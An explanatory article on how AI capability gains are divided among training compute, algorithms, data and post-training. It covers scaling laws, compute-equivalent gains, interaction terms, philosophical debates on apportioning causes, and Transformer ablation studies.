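# How AI capability gains are divided among compute, algorithms, data and post-training

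## What is being divided, and in what units

Attributing an AI capability gain means dividing the improvement from an older AI model to a newer one among the things developers changed in between. Researchers usually group those things into four inputs: training compute, algorithms, data and post-training. The division is hard because developers seldom change one input at a time. A company building a new language model, a program that learns to predict text, will typically run more chips for longer, revise the network's design, clean up the training text and extend post-training, the further training that comes at the end. The new model then beats the old one on nearly every test, but comparing the two does not show how much of the gain came from the extra compute, because all four inputs changed.

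### The four inputs and their borders

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic in a training run, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication of two numbers. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) listed compute, algorithmic innovation and data as the three factors that drive AI forward, and noted that algorithmic progress had been the hardest to quantify.

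*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses "algorithm" broadly, to cover the network's architecture, the optimizer that adjusts the network during training, and the choice between a bigger model and more training text. Data means the amount and quality of the material the model learns from. Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, the long first run on general text. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) also counts prompting methods and tools such as a web browser, some of which need no extra training.

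These definitions overlap, most of all between data and algorithms. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the rise in capability that growth in training compute does not explain. Economists measure productivity in the same way, as the growth that labour and capital do not explain. The unexplained part includes the effects of everything that nobody measured separately, such as cleaner training text. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to the results of more than 200 language models and acknowledged that it could not separate the effect of better data from that of better use of the same data.

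Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, thinks a large part of what is labelled algorithmic progress is really data progress. He grants a few real algorithmic advances, chiefly a form of reinforcement learning and mid-training, the stage between pretraining and post-training, but adds that both depend heavily on their datasets. Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 paper, has since moved in this direction. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, he calls "algorithmic progress" probably a misnomer and prefers "software progress", which covers both algorithms and data. Experiments can separate the two more sharply than historical studies can, because experimenters can change the model recipe and the dataset independently. The essay *pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on Dwarkesh Patel's website,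 does this with model recipes from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and datasets from OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of web pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and more carefully filtered.

Reinforcement learning causes a different problem because it uses compute, often a lot of it, yet people classify it as post-training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), pretraining and reinforcement learning share one fixed compute budget, so each extra token (a word or part of a word) of pretraining leaves less for reinforcement learning. Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, further divides reinforcement-learning compute into generating attempts, updating the model and scoring the attempts. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) shows how much the accounting matters by plotting the same trained models twice,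 once against all training compute and once with the shared pretraining compute subtracted. Accuracy is identical in both plots, and only the compute figures change. An analyst who counts reinforcement-learning FLOP as compute and also credits post-training with the whole gain from reinforcement learning is counting the same contribution twice.

In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. Analysts normally count only the compute used to train the small model, so they attribute gains from the teacher's compute to better data or algorithms. Ho's essay cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the teacher's training compute.

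### Loss and the scaling law

Dividing a gain requires a way to measure it, and the standard measure for pretraining is loss. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) defines the loss as cross-entropy in nats, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A lower loss is better. A loss of 1.94 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about one in seven for the right token.

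A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts this loss from the size of a model, its training data or its training compute. The one that later work on attribution mostly starts from comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the penalty for limited training data. A and B set how large the two penalties are, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

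Compute enters through the approximation

C = 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP. The 6 comes from counting operations, as Kaplan and colleagues did. When the network processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, or 4 FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues checked the shortcut against a full count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found the two within about 10% of each other.

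Their main comparison is between Gopher, an existing model, and Chinchilla, which they trained on about the same compute budget to test their law. The table gives the two formulas' predictions based on the models' published sizes.

| Model | N | D | C = 6ND | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

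Chinchilla is a quarter of Gopher's size but performs better, because Gopher was trained on too little text for its size. Chinchilla was trained on almost five times as much text, which suggests crediting the gain to data. But Gundlach and colleagues would count it as algorithmic, because the improvement was in the rule for allocating a given compute budget. The amount of data is already a factor in C, so listing "data" beside "compute" counts the same tokens twice unless "data" means data quality. Ho and colleagues deal with this by dividing gains among model size, amount of data and how efficiently training uses each, and they treat model size and amount of data together as compute scaling.

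The five constants describe one way of training models. A better architecture or a cleaner dataset changes the constants, and the formula has no term for post-training.

### The compute multiplier

Loss works for pretraining, but people mostly care about what a model can do, and scores on different tests are hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues ask how 10% more accuracy on a mathematics benchmark should weigh against 10% more on a knowledge quiz. Even on a single test, equal gains in accuracy may not represent equal progress. Hernandez and Brown point out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%.

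The usual solution is to express every improvement in training compute. Suppose an old recipe needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new recipe needs 5 × 10^23. The new recipe has a compute multiplier of 2 because it needs half the compute. In an early measurement of this sort, Hernandez and Brown retrained a series of image classifiers and found that matching AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019.

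The name "compute-equivalent gain", or CEG, comes from Davidson and colleagues, who devised it to compare post-training methods. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C, without the improvement, and measure its performance p.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C and with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach p*.
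4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

If the unimproved model would need five times the compute to match the improved one, the gain is 5. Both models must make the best use of their compute, since a badly trained baseline would make the improvement look larger than it is. The gain is also specific to the benchmark used to measure it. Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain of 5 on one benchmark may not be worth as much overall as five times the compute, because extra compute tends to help across many tasks, while learning to use a calculator, for example, helps with few.

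Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says that leading AI companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and occasionally 10 (quoted in Josephson, 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). Giving a multiplier as a single number is a simplification, since it can change with the amount of compute.

### Effective compute and why logarithms

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. It can be calculated once the algorithmic gain is expressed as a compute multiplier. Hernandez and Brown estimated that between 2012 and 2018 the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold while algorithms became 25 times more efficient, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. They meant that matching 2018 capabilities by scaling up 2012 methods would have taken 7.5 million times the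 compute used in 2012. They called the estimate speculative.

To divide such a product into shares, researchers take logarithms. Ho and colleagues put the growth of physical compute between 2014 and 2023 at about a million-fold and the algorithmic gain at about 22,000-fold, in what they describe as a naive extrapolation. Multiplied together, these make a gain of 22 billion-fold. In base-ten logarithms, the million becomes 6 and the 22,000 becomes 4.3, which add up to 10.3, so compute's share is 58%. Adding the raw factors instead would give compute a 98% share, which makes no sense for quantities that multiply. On the logarithmic scale, a 100× improvement counts for only twice as much as a 10× improvement.

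The scaling law gives a second reason. If a developer always splits the budget optimally between N and D, the fitted exponents imply that every tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the loss above E. Going from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP therefore gives the same proportional reduction as going from 10^22 to 10^23, although it takes ten times as much additional compute.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that uses effective compute, lists weaknesses of the concept. One is that algorithms may reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than they make new capabilities possible, and a single multiplier does not separate the two effects. For example, Ho's essay for Epoch AI notes that distillation reduces the compute needed to match a larger model's capabilities but does not take a developer beyond them.

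### Three questions behind a "share of progress"

Even when the inputs are clearly separated and the gain has a unit, "How much was due to compute?" can mean three things: how the past gain should be divided among the inputs, how much worse the new model would have been without the extra compute, or how much the model would gain from more compute now. The answers can differ widely for the same pair of models.

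When researchers divide a past gain among its inputs, the shares must add up to the whole. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, divided gains in image classification this way and found that algorithms were roughly as important as scaling compute. Forecasters want such a division so that they can project each input separately, for instance if they expect spending on chips to slow while research continues.

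An input's contribution can also be measured by how much capability a model would have lost without it. This usually means estimating the performance of a system nobody built, and the estimates for several inputs need not sum to 100%. The measure matters to designers of compute limits, because a limit stops growth in one input and leaves the others alone. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *revisiting algorithmic progress* argues that a pause on very large training runs would stop the growth of training compute, but algorithmic research would mostly continue because it relies on many small runs. The efficiency multiplier matters to regulators too. If algorithms have become ten times more efficient since a government set a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a developer can now do under the limit what used to take 10^27. Josephson draws a similar conclusion from algorithmic gains that work even at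 small scale, which he says make thresholds increasingly difficult to define.

The benefit of adding a little more of an input depends on what the developer already has. In the scaling law, doubling the parameters (N) takes the same compute as doubling the training text (D). For Gopher, doubling the parameters would have lowered the predicted loss by about 0.01 nats and doubling the text by about 0.04, and neither figure depends on how much each input had contributed to Gopher's lead over earlier models. Developers need estimates like these to allocate a budget, and forecasters need them to judge whether AI could improve quickly through better algorithms alone, with total compute held constant. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the forecasters' question as the one people ultimately care about, and distinguishes it from narrower questions that existing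 data can address. Records of past models are a weak guide to the answer. They show what GPT-4 could do, for example, but, as Ho observes, not how much ten times the compute would have added with the techniques of the day.

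## Counterfactual contributions and interaction

Suppose a developer had built an old model, a new one and every version in between. The table gives invented test scores, out of 100, for all eight combinations of old and new compute (C), algorithms (A) and post-training (P), with the data unchanged.

| New inputs | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 20 |
| C | 35 |
| A | 28 |
| P | 21 |
| C and A | 50 |
| C and P | 45 |
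| A and P | 31 |
| C, A and P | 70 |

Inputs not listed in a row stay at their old level. The model in row A, for example, has new algorithms but the old amount of compute and the old post-training. Upgrading all three inputs raises the score from 20 to 70, a gain of 50 points to divide among them.

### Adding one input or taking one out

An input's add-one-in contribution is the gain from giving the old model that input and leaving the rest old. Its leave-one-out contribution is the loss from returning that one input of the new model to its old state. Write v(S) for the score of a model in which the inputs in the set S are new, N for the set of all inputs and ∅ for the empty set, in which no input is new. Then, for an input i,

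add-one-in = v({i}) − v(∅)

leave-one-out = v(N) − v(N without i)

The same two formulas appear in *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which covers methods that explain a trained model's predictions by withholding features from it. For the invented scores they give:

| Input | Add-one-in | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 35 − 20 = 15 | 70 − 31 = 39 |
| Algorithms | 28 − 20 = 8 | 70 − 45 = 25 |
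| Post-training | 21 − 20 = 1 | 70 − 50 = 20 |
| Sum | 24 | 84 |

The add-one-in contributions sum to less than half of the 50-point gain, and the leave-one-out contributions sum to far more than 50. The new post-training, for example, adds 1 point to the old model and 20 points to the new one. This could happen if it taught models to work through long problems and the old model made too many mistakes along the way to benefit. Both figures are correct, but they suit different decisions. For compute, a regulator weighing a limit needs the leave-one-out figure of 39 points, while a developer who still has the old model and is considering buying more chips needs the add-one-in figure of 15.

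Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate what fraction of deaths a population would avoid without a given risk factor. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* discusses a 2017 study of esophageal cancer, which attributed 39.1% of deaths to smoking, 31.8% to alcohol, 19.0% to a diet low in fruit, 18.6% to high body mass index and 7.3% to chewing tobacco, for a total of 115.8%. Sums above 100% are possible because a case that needed several risk factors counts under each of them, as *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* explains using cardiovascular disease. This overlap helps prevention because such a case can be avoided in more than one way.

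With four inputs, either measure requires five models, a starting model and one more for each input. Building every combination requires 16, and that number doubles with each further input.

### Interaction terms

The two sums differ because of interactions. The interaction of two inputs is what they add together beyond the sum of what each adds alone. Lunt, Chandan and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-variate factorisation of numerical simulations*, give the formulas for climate models, following a method that Stein and Alpert proposed in 1993. For compute and algorithms the term is

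I(CA) = v(CA) − v(C) − v(A) + v(∅) = 50 − 35 − 28 + 20 = 7

Upgrading both inputs adds 30 points, and their separate effects of 15 and 8 explain 23 of them. The same calculation gives 9 for compute and post-training (45 − 35 − 21 + 20) and 2 for algorithms and post-training (31 − 28 − 21 + 20). The three-way interaction is whatever remains of the total gain after the single effects and the pairs:

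I(CAP) = 70 − (50 + 45 + 31) + (35 + 28 + 21) − 20 = 8

It also measures how much a pair's interaction changes when the third input is upgraded. Compute and algorithms have an interaction of 7 with the old post-training and of 15 with the new (70 − 45 − 31 + 21), a difference of 8. The seven terms together make up the whole gain:

15 + 8 + 1 + 7 + 9 + 2 + 8 = 50

The add-one-in contributions omit all 26 points of interaction. An input's leave-one-out contribution includes every interaction involving that input, so compute's is 15 + 7 + 9 + 8 = 39. Adding up the leave-one-out contributions therefore counts each pairwise interaction twice and the three-way interaction three times, which gives 24 + (2 × 18) + (3 × 8) = 84.

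In general, when inputs depend on each other, their interactions are positive and the leave-one-out contributions sum to more than the total gain. When inputs overlap, their interactions are negative and the add-one-in contributions sum to more than the total gain. Suppose that more compute and better post-training would each fix mostly the same arithmetic mistakes. The old model scores 20, either upgrade alone raises the score to 30, and both together raise it to 32. The total gain is 12, but the add-one-in contributions are 10 each and the leave-one-out contributions are 2 each. With three or more inputs, some interactions can be positive and others negative, so the two sums can both exceed the total or both fall short of it.

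Interaction terms also depend on which model the analyst starts from, as Lunt and colleagues point out about Stein and Alpert's method. Starting from the new model and taking inputs away gives single losses of 39, 25 and 20. The pair terms are then −15 for compute and algorithms, −17 for compute and post-training and −10 for algorithms and post-training, and the three-way term is still 8. All seven terms again sum to 50. But the pairs that seemed complementary now seem to overlap, because going back to the old algorithms reduces performance less when the compute has already been taken away.

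### How the scale changes the interaction

When two improvements multiply, their effects interact in raw units but not in logarithms. Suppose a developer uses ten times more compute and algorithms that are three times more efficient. If the old model has 1 unit of effective compute, the new compute alone would give 10, the new algorithms alone 3, and both together 30. In raw units, the gain of 29 consists of 9 from compute, 2 from algorithms and an interaction of 18. In base-ten logarithms, the four values are 0, 1, 0.48 and 1.48, so the gain is the sum of the two separate effects.

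In the statistical model that Erdil and Besiroglu fitted to image classifiers, the logarithm of effective compute is a constant plus one term that grows with the year and another that grows with the logarithm of physical compute. Because these terms are added, progress over time and physical compute cannot interact on that scale, whatever data the model is fitted to. They do interact in predicted accuracy, because the model converts effective compute into accuracy through an S-shaped curve that levels off near 100%. The same increase in effective compute adds fewer percentage points near the top of the curve than in the middle.

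Taking logarithms of the eight invented scores removes only some of the interaction. New compute alone multiplies the old score by 1.75, and new algorithms alone multiply it by 1.4. If these effects multiplied, the two together would raise the score 2.45-fold, close to the actual 2.5. For compute and post-training, the separate factors of 1.75 and 1.05 give a product of 1.84, well below the actual 2.25. Some interactions remain under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. For example, if a new training method helps large models but harms small ones, the direction of its effect depends on compute on every such scale.

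Percentages can fail to add up even when the underlying quantities do. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example with two exposures that never occur in the same person. One affects 20% of people and doubles their risk, and the other affects 30% and triples it. For every case that would occur anyway, the first exposure causes 0.2 extra cases and the second causes 0.6, which add up to 0.8. But under the standard formula, the fraction of cases due to the first exposure is 16.7% and the fraction due to the second is 37.5%, a total of 54.2%, while the fraction due to both is about 44%. The totals differ because the formula divides the extra cases by 1.2 for the first exposure, 1.6 for the second and 1.8 for both.

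### The argument that shares do not exist

If an input's contribution depends on the other inputs, the starting point and the scale, perhaps it has no true share to find. The geneticist Richard Lewontin reached a conclusion of this kind about genes and environment. Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, argued that when causes interact to produce an event, it is "conceptually impossible" to assign each a quantity. Applied to the new AI model, with the unstated step written out, the argument runs:

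1. The model's score results from compute, algorithms and post-training acting together.
2. These inputs interact, so the effect of changing one depends on the state of the others.
3. An input's share of a single result would have to be an amount that the input supplied whatever the others were doing.
4. When inputs interact, there is no such amount.
5. Therefore the inputs have no shares of this model's score.

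Lewontin compared two pairs of workers. If two men each lay bricks in a wall, counting the bricks measures their contributions fairly. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. In the invented table, new compute adds 15 points when both other inputs are old, 22 with new algorithms, 24 with new post-training and 39 with both, so no single figure measures compute's contribution.

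Apportioning does work in some parts of science. The philosopher Elliott Sober's 1988 essay *Apportioning causal responsibility* (reprinted in Sober, 2010) asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity, a question that makes sense in classical physics. Newton's law of gravity gives one force from the masses, and Coulomb's law gives the other from the charges. A physicist can work out each force without knowing the other, both come in the same unit, and a simple rule combines them. AI researchers have no equivalent law for the points that an algorithm produces by itself, because an algorithm without compute produces no model.

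Geneticists could not divide one person's height between genes and environment, so their standard method was to ask how much of the variation in height across a population was associated with variation in each. Lewontin also rejected this method, called analysis of variance. Its results apply only to the population the data came from. If every AI developer used the same amount of compute one year, compute would explain none of the differences between that year's models, however much it mattered to all of them.

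Removing a source of variation can increase the variation in scores. The eight invented scores have a variance (average squared distance from the mean) of 248, while the scores of the four models with new post-training have a variance of 339. Giving every model the new post-training would make their inputs more similar but spread their scores further apart, because the new post-training helps the strong models most.

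Lewontin allowed that analysis of variance does recover how the causes work if their effects are additive, meaning that each cause makes the same difference at every level of the others. But he warned that finding little interaction does not justify assuming additivity, since a study confined to a narrow range of conditions will usually underestimate interaction. An experimenter who varied only algorithms and post-training, using the old amount of compute, would find an interaction of 2 points and could easily dismiss it. With the new amount of compute, the interaction between the same two inputs is 10 points.

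He wanted geneticists to study the norm of reaction instead, a record of the outcome for each combination of genes and environment. The table of eight scores is a record of this kind for AI inputs. His argument challenges only the further step of dividing the 50 points, not the add-one-in and leave-one-out contributions, which come straight from the table.

### When neither input does anything alone

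The argument is easiest to test on a case where the entire gain comes from interaction. Suppose a benchmark requires a model to operate a piece of software, which takes both a large base model and training in how to use the software. The old model scores 0. Adding only compute or only the new post-training leaves the score at 0, but adding both raises it to 40.

Compute and post-training each have an add-one-in contribution of 0 points and a leave-one-out contribution of 40. An analyst who upgrades compute first credits all 40 points to post-training, and one who upgrades post-training first credits them all to compute. Changing the scale does not remove this dependence on order, because the three models that score 0 have equal scores on any scale, so neither input has a measured effect on its own.

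The two inputs have identical scores, so splitting the 40 points equally seems natural, and it is the only split that adds up to 40 and treats them alike. An accountant who knew that the compute cost $90 million and the post-training $10 million might prefer to assign 36 points to compute and 4 to post-training. The four scores cannot determine which split is right. Lewontin's conclusion holds here to the extent that neither input produced 20 points in the way that a bricklayer lays 20 bricks. Still, removing either upgrade would lose all 40 points, and a regulator or developer can act on that.

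### Dividing by a stated rule

Robert Northcott, a philosopher of science, disputes the third premise. He accepts that a cause's strength varies with circumstances but denies that this makes it meaningless. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, describes the view he opposes as widely accepted in biology: because genes and environment are inextricably entangled, it makes no sense to give either one particular credit for a single trait. His alternative definition, in Northcott (2008), *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, is

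strength of C = E(C₁ and W) − E(C₀ and W)

where E is the size of the effect, C₁ is the actual level of the cause, C₀ is the level chosen for comparison and W is everything else, held fixed. In his invented example, a genetically modified plant grown with expensive fertilizer reaches a height of 85 units. With average fertilizer it would have reached 55, so the expensive fertilizer has a strength of 30 relative to the average one. An ordinary breed with the same expensive fertilizer would have reached 80, which gives the modified breed a strength of 5.

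Other comparisons would give different figures, and Northcott thinks they should, because which cause matters more depends on the choice being made. He imagines a farmer whose field is divided equally among three breeds and three fertilizers. Putting half the plants on the expensive fertilizer would raise the average height by 7.5 units, while making two-thirds of them the modified breed would raise it by 2.5. If the farmer could afford the expensive fertilizer for only 40% of the plants but could switch the whole field to the modified breed, the fertilizer would add 3 units and the breed 5.

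On this account, genes and environment seem impossible to compare because people imagine each one completely absent. A plant with no genes or no environment has no height, so each gets credit for all of its height. The same happens with AI inputs when the comparison is with no compute or no algorithm. Comparing an input's new level with its old level usually avoids this problem, but not in the software benchmark, where returning either input to its old level is as bad as removing it completely.

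Northcott's reply defends the idea of separate contributions, but it does not make them sum to the total. The add-one-in and leave-one-out figures both fit his formula, with different backgrounds W, but the first set sums to 24 points and the second to 84. An analyst who wants to divide the 50 points into shares also needs a rule for handling the interactions.

One possible rule is to upgrade the inputs in a fixed order and credit each with the increase at its step. For the order compute, algorithms, post-training, the credits are 15, 15 and 20, and for the reverse order they are 39 for compute, 10 for algorithms and 1 for post-training. Both sum to 50. Lunt and colleagues faced this choice in dividing the warmth of the Pliocene, about 3 million years ago, between higher carbon dioxide and smaller ice sheets. They wanted a division to have four properties:

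- Uniqueness: the method gives a single answer.
- Symmetry: explaining why the Pliocene was warmer gives the same figures as explaining why the later climate was colder.
- Completeness: the terms sum to the whole change.
- Purity: every term belongs to one factor, with no interactions left over.

Upgrading in a fixed order is complete and pure but not unique. Averaging over every order satisfies all four and produces the Shapley value.

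Interactions can be reported separately instead of being divided among the factors, as *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* does in the esophageal cancer example. Under the paper's assumptions, the five risk factors acting separately account for 41.9% of deaths, their interactions for about 33% and other causes for 25.4%. This shows how much of the burden depends on combinations of factors, but it doesn't give smoking a single share.

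A rule for dividing a change among its causes can be useful without uncovering a natural share if people need a complete account that they can reproduce. Banks forecast losses for stress tests and for their accounts, and when a new forecast differs from the last one, someone has to explain how the changed inputs produced the gap. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) notes that switching the inputs one at a time explains the whole gap in any order, but the amount assigned to each input depends on the order. It averages over all the orders to avoid an arbitrary choice. Analysts with the same forecasting system and the same two sets of inputs will then get the same division. The division doesn't show what the forecast would have been with one input back at its old value, but analysts can calculate that directly with the system.

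## Ablation: changing one component at a time

To divide a gain, researchers need models that differ in known ways, which commercial releases rarely provide. They can create such models through an ablation, in which they change one component of a training recipe and measure the effect. In most ablations of language models, researchers compare parts of the algorithm, such as architectural choices or optimizers, and report the result as a compute multiplier.

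### The procedure

1. Fix a baseline, meaning a complete recipe, a dataset and a way of measuring loss.
2. Revert one component to an older version and leave the rest alone.
3. Retune the hyperparameters, which are the settings people choose before training starts. The most important is usually the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's parameters.
4. Train both models and record how much compute each has used as its loss falls.
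5. Pick a loss that both models reach, and divide the reverted model's compute by the baseline's to get the component's multiplier.

A learning rate that suits one design can be much too high or too low for another, so without retuning, the experiment may measure the effect of a bad setting along with the effect of the component.

Researchers can start from a new recipe and revert one component at a time, which gives leave-one-out contributions, or start from an old recipe and add one new component at a time, which gives add-one-in contributions. Either way, if the components do not interact on a logarithmic scale, the product of their separate multipliers should equal the multiplier for changing all of them together. Researchers can check this by changing several components at once.

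### Reverting parts of a modern Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on the Transformer, the network design used in nearly all current language models. Their baseline was a modern version with only 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Its training compute was about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP by the formula C = 6ND. They trained each reverted model at three learning rates, roughly 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01, and tried rates outside that range if the middle one was not the best.

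The compute multipliers were measured at a loss of 5.3 nats, the lowest that the worst reverted model could reach. At that loss, a model typically assigns the correct token a probability of about one in 200, so the multipliers describe very weak models.

| Component | Older version | Newer version | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function, the non-linear step inside each layer | GeLU | SwiGLU, which adds a learned gate | 1.17 |
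| Positional encoding, which tells the model the order of the tokens | Sinusoidal, which adds a fixed wave pattern | Rotary, which rotates each token's internal numbers by an angle set by its position | 1.44 |
| Placement of normalization, the rescaling that keeps internal numbers in a steady range | After each block of the network | Before each block (pre-norm) | 1.87 |
| Type of normalization | LayerNorm | RMSNorm, which skips subtracting the mean | 1.09 |
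| Optimizer | SGD, which uses one step size for all parameters | AdamW, which adapts the step to each parameter | 1.67 |
| Learning-rate schedule, the plan for changing the learning rate during training | Inverse square-root decay | Cosine decay | under 1.05 |

Several of these figures depend on the setup. The models read only 128 tokens at a time, and researchers developed rotary encodings largely for longer texts, so the 1.44 figure may not hold at other lengths. Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier estimates of the gain from rotary encodings that range from 10% to 70%. The optimizer result is even more sensitive to the setup. Gundlach and colleagues found it almost impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with SGD when the batch, the group of text sequences used for each update, was larger than 128. The multiplier of 1.67 comes from a batch of 64 and SGD settings recommended by Srećković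 and colleagues, who argue that the gap between optimizers nearly disappears with even smaller batches.

Gundlach and colleagues found that papers proposing an improvement tend to report much larger gains for it than later papers that use it as a baseline. The gains in their own ablations were closer to those in the later papers.

Some components do not suit this procedure. Changing the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, changes what the loss measures. Longer tokens are harder to predict individually, so loss per token can rise even if the model predicts the whole text equally well. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, are hard to train at small sizes. For both, Gundlach and colleagues relied on estimates from other papers.

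### Reverting several parts together

To check whether the multipliers combine, Gundlach and colleagues built what they call a "Retro" Transformer, which resembles the original 2017 design. It uses the older activation function, normalization, positional encoding and learning-rate schedule, but keeps AdamW. Multiplying the separate results predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient. The calculation is roughly

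1.17 × 1.44 × 1.87 × 1.09 × 1.03 ≈ 3.55

where the last factor is the small gain from the schedule. The measured multiplier was 1.33. In logarithms, the separate effects add up to more than four times the joint effect.

They explain the gap with an analogy. If a mechanic put a Ford Model T engine into a modern car, the car could run much worse than before because its other parts do not fit that engine. Someone who swapped in old parts one at a time would record a large loss for each and overestimate the total progress since the Model T. In the terms of the invented test scores, the parts are inputs that depend on each other. A modern engine improves performance more in a modern car than in an old one, so the leave-one-out contributions count the shared benefit several times.

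By the same analogy, a modern engine would do little for a Model T. If the Transformer behaves the same way, adding each modern part to the Retro version on its own should produce multipliers whose product is below 1.33. Four more ablations, run in the opposite direction, could test this.

Gundlach and colleagues also made a comparison starting from the LSTM, a design that reads text one token at a time and was standard before the Transformer. They measured a multiplier of 7.9 for the whole step from LSTM to modern Transformer, while multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7. This gap adds little evidence beyond the Retro result, because almost all of it comes from the same four components. The predicted 21.7 is the earlier 3.55 times the gain from a separate step, LSTM to Retro Transformer, which must be about 6.1. Dividing the measured 7.9 by 1.33 gives nearly the same value for that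 step, 5.9.

A footnote in the paper makes the size of the disagreement much less certain. The multipliers 1.33 and 7.9 come from scaling fits, which are curves drawn through the results of models of many sizes. Using individual training runs instead gives 2.7 for modern against Retro and 5.9 for modern against LSTM.

| Comparison | Predicted by multiplication | Measured from scaling fits | Measured from training curves |
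|---|---|---|---|
| Retro to modern Transformer | 3.55 | 1.33 | 2.7 |
| LSTM to modern Transformer | 21.7 | 7.9 | 5.9 |

The prediction for the four components is too high by a factor of 2.7 with the scaling fits but only 1.3 with the training curves. Overestimating each of the four multipliers by 7% would produce the smaller gap.

The LSTM row has a larger gap, 5.9 against a predicted 21.7, mostly because the prediction includes a step of about 6 from LSTM to Retro Transformer. In the training curves, that step is only 2.2 (5.9 divided by 2.7). Using 2.2 lowers the prediction to 7.8, which is again too high by a factor of 1.3.

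Multiplying the ablation results overstates the joint gain under both methods, but the error is large under one and modest under the other. The training curves are arguably the fairer comparison, because the single-component multipliers also came from a model of one size. The result supports caution about multiplying, but it doesn't establish a standard correction factor.

### Adding parts to an older model

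Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, worked in the opposite direction, adding components to a plain version of nanoGPT, a compact reimplementation of GPT-2. They trained models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters, each for 50,000 steps. They measured how soon each variant reached the plain model's final loss, so a variant that got there after 25,000 steps had a multiplier of 2.

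The five components were LayerNorm, rotary encodings, FlashAttention, multi-query attention and sparse attention. Attention is the operation in which each token draws information from earlier ones. FlashAttention runs this operation faster, while multi-query and sparse attention change the operation itself. Multi-query attention shares some of the calculation to save memory, and sparse attention restricts each token to only some of the earlier tokens.

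| Added to the plain model | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encodings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Product of these three | 3.65 | 1.92 |
| All three together, measured | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The gains from the three components multiply almost perfectly. The measured joint multipliers are only 5% and 6% below the products of the individual ones, which is about the size of the noise. FlashAttention gives a rough idea of that noise. It reorganizes the arithmetic to suit the chip's memory without changing the attention mechanism, so its multiplier should be 1, but its measured multiplier was 1.06 at the smaller size.

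Sanderson and colleagues suggest that the strong joint result points to cooperation between the components. The percentage gains fit this, since 84%, 87% and 6% sum to 177% and the joint gain is 248%. But there is no sign of cooperation on a logarithmic scale, where the separate gains sum to slightly more than the joint gain. Under the car-engine analogy, the gains from adding parts singly to an old system should sum to less than the joint gain. This result doesn't refute that explanation for the Retro Transformer, though, because the experiment tested different parts on a different baseline.

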